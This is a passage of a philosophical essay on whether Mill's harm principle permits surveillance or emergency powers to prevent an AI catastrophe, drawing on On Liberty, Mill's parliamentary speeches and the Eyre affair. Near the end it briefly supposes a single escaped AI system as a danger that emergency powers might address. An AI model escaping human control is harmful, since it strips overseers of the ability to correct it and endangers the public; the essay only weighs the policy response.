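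Ten, who thinks Mill isn't always a utilitarian, believes that Mill's principle sets absolute limits on the reasons for interference but doesn't exempt any area of life. Dislike, disapproval and concern for a person's own good never justify coercing him. The prevention of harm to others is always relevant, and an AI catastrophe would be harm to others. So even on Ten's reading, no activity is permanently off limits to a government that has good evidence of a catastrophe.

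On Ten's reading, people can't use strong feelings to make up for weak evidence of harm. In his example, Mill would accept evidence that pornography causes crime as a reason to ban it, but people without that evidence could not appeal to their disgust instead. Likewise, someone who can't show that a model is dangerous can't justify restricting it by pointing out how many people hate AI. Ten also thinks that Mill cares about how harm is distributed, not only its total. This suggests a further objection to measures that slightly reduce everyone's risk by ruining the lives of a few harmless people.

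### Exceptions in Mill's own work

The exception that best fits AI is in the first chapter of *On Liberty*. Ancient states thought they were entitled to regulate every part of private life. Mill says this "may have been admissible" in small republics surrounded by powerful enemies, because even a brief lapse of energy and self-command could be fatal, so they could not safely wait for the good effects of freedom.

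People who fear extinction could say that AI puts every country in this position. The passage gives them some support, because Mill's reason is that one lapse may be fatal, and he sets no time limit. But he writes only that the practice "may have been" admissible, and he is explaining a way of thinking he wants readers to abandon. He then says that the greater size of modern states, and above all the separation of religious from political authority, prevented so much interference in private life. He doesn't discuss what should happen if a large modern state became as fragile as a small ancient one, so it would be rash to base a permanent system of surveillance on such a brief remark.

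Mill is more careful about temporary dictatorship. He says he is "far from condemning" it "in cases of extreme exigency", and that free nations have sometimes chosen it as a medicine when nothing less violent would work. But he excuses it only if the dictator, like the Greek lawgivers Solon of Athens and Pittacus of Mytilene, uses all his power to remove the obstacles that keep the nation from freedom. This condition is so demanding that a government that took emergency powers to find a dangerous AI system, and then used them to catch tax evaders, would fail it. The condition also suggests that Mill was thinking more of political troubles, such as a corrupt ruling class, than of physical dangers. Still, counting the imminent death of the population as an obstacle to its freedom stretches the condition only a little.

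Readers who think catastrophic stakes can override the harm principle also cite the last chapter of Mill's *Utilitarianism*, where they take him to allow stealing food or medicine, or forcing a doctor to help, if there is no other way to save a life. They reason that if one life can outweigh a rule of justice, eight billion surely can. The example gives them limited support, because it is about a known person who will otherwise die, not a possible disaster. *On Liberty* also already lets society compel people to carry out easy rescues, so forcing a doctor to treat a dying man looks more like an application of the harm principle than a breach of it.

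Mill also had to respond to a real emergency as a member of Parliament in 1866, when the government asked for power to detain people in Ireland whom it merely suspected of conspiring against it. In the speech quoted in Liberty Fund's *J.S. Mill in a speech before parliament denounced the suspension*, Mill agreed that the bill was a cause for "shame and humiliation". He compared England's position to the practice of flogging, which he thought was probably "a necessary abomination" in a few cases, but he said that a captain or schoolmaster who needed it to keep his authority deserved a flogging himself. So Mill could accept that a harsh power was sometimes necessary and still blame the people who had come to need it. By the end of July, ministers were asking to extend the Irish power, and UK Parliament's *Commons Sitting of 31 July 1866* lists the extension's first reading.

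The House spent much longer that day on Jamaica. In October 1865 the island's governor, Edward Eyre, had declared martial law after a rebellion at Morant Bay, and troops killed hundreds of people. In his autobiography, excerpted in Liberty Fund's *John Stuart Mill on the “atrocities” committed by Governor Eyre*, Mill writes that "rage and panic" had exaggerated the disturbance into a planned rebellion, and that military courts kept passing sentences for weeks after it ended. A royal commission criticized the violence but declined to condemn martial law in principle, according to *Rereading Morant Bay*. Mill chaired a committee that, according to Riley, tried for two years to persuade the government to prosecute Eyre, without success. Mill evidently didn't think an emergency excused an official from answering for what he did during it.

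### Large stakes and good evidence

Suppose the police learn that a man has made a highly infectious virus and hidden a flask of it in one of a city's 400,000 flats, with a timer that will open it in four days. They can search every flat in three days, but nearly all the residents are harmless, and some of them object. It is hard to believe that Mill would forbid the search. He defends liberty because it serves people's interests, and all of those interests depend on their survival.

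Now suppose an official wants to monitor every computer in the country permanently, because somebody might one day train a system that kills everyone. The stakes are higher than in the first case, but the argument for interference is much weaker. The police have evidence of a particular danger, they will leave after three days, and they will find out whether they were right. The official has none of these advantages, and if no catastrophe happens, he can say that the monitoring prevented it.

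So high stakes alone can't justify overriding the principle. If they could, the principle would protect nobody from an official willing to claim that the stakes were high enough, and the problem of tiny probabilities would return. Mill knew this kind of argument from the history of religious persecution. In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, he imagines an opponent who thinks it cowardly to tolerate doctrines that endanger mankind "either in this life or in another". A sincere inquisitor believes that heresy sends people to hell for ever, which would be worse than extinction. Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, shows that an inquisitor could even claim to follow the harm principle, by counting eternal damnation as a harm that government must protect people from. Tahzib concludes that the principle needs some constraint on the theories people combine with it,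 and suggests that one option is to require minimal plausibility.

Mill replies to his opponent that we may act on an opinion only if others are free to contradict it, an argument that doesn't depend on whether hell exists. If a government silences everyone who doubts that a catastrophe is coming, it destroys its own grounds for believing that one is. This is a strong argument against using an override to suppress debate about the danger, but not against withholding the exact recipe for a virus.

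### When an override could fit Mill's reasons

An override could be consistent with Mill's reasons, but only if the government had evidence of a specified danger, as the police have in the case of the flask. A very grave harm can justify acting on a fairly low probability, but the mere possibility of such a harm isn't evidence of it. Critics would also have to remain free to say that the government was wrong.

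The override would also have to be a last resort. At the end of 2026 this condition rules out general surveillance to prevent an AI catastrophe, because a government can still inspect the few companies that train the most capable models, and stop them if necessary. A government that failed to do so through laziness, or because the companies are powerful, still wouldn't be entitled to monitor everybody else. The position would change if people could train such models at home, or if millions already had the weights of a system that could cause mass death.

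In his remarks on dictatorship, Mill adds that the people should grant the power freely and for a strictly limited time, and that the holder should use it only to end the danger and restore their freedom. A legislature could meet part of this condition by passing the emergency law in calm times, with a short expiry date and a ban on using what officials find for any other purpose. Mill's campaign against Eyre suggests that courts should be able to try officials afterwards, including those who sincerely believed they were preventing a disaster. A drawback is that some officials might then hesitate in a real emergency, though a court could take into account what they reasonably believed at the time.

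These conditions work for a danger that ends, such as a hidden flask or a single escaped AI system, but not for Bostrom's imagined world, in which anyone can always build a bomb from household materials. If the power lapsed there, a catastrophe would soon follow, and if it were endlessly renewed, it would amount to permanent surveillance. Mill's passage on small republics suggests he might have accepted such surveillance, while his attack on the good despot suggests he would have thought the survivors badly stunted. He never had to choose between these positions, because no technology of his time could put a large country in constant danger of destruction by one of its own citizens.
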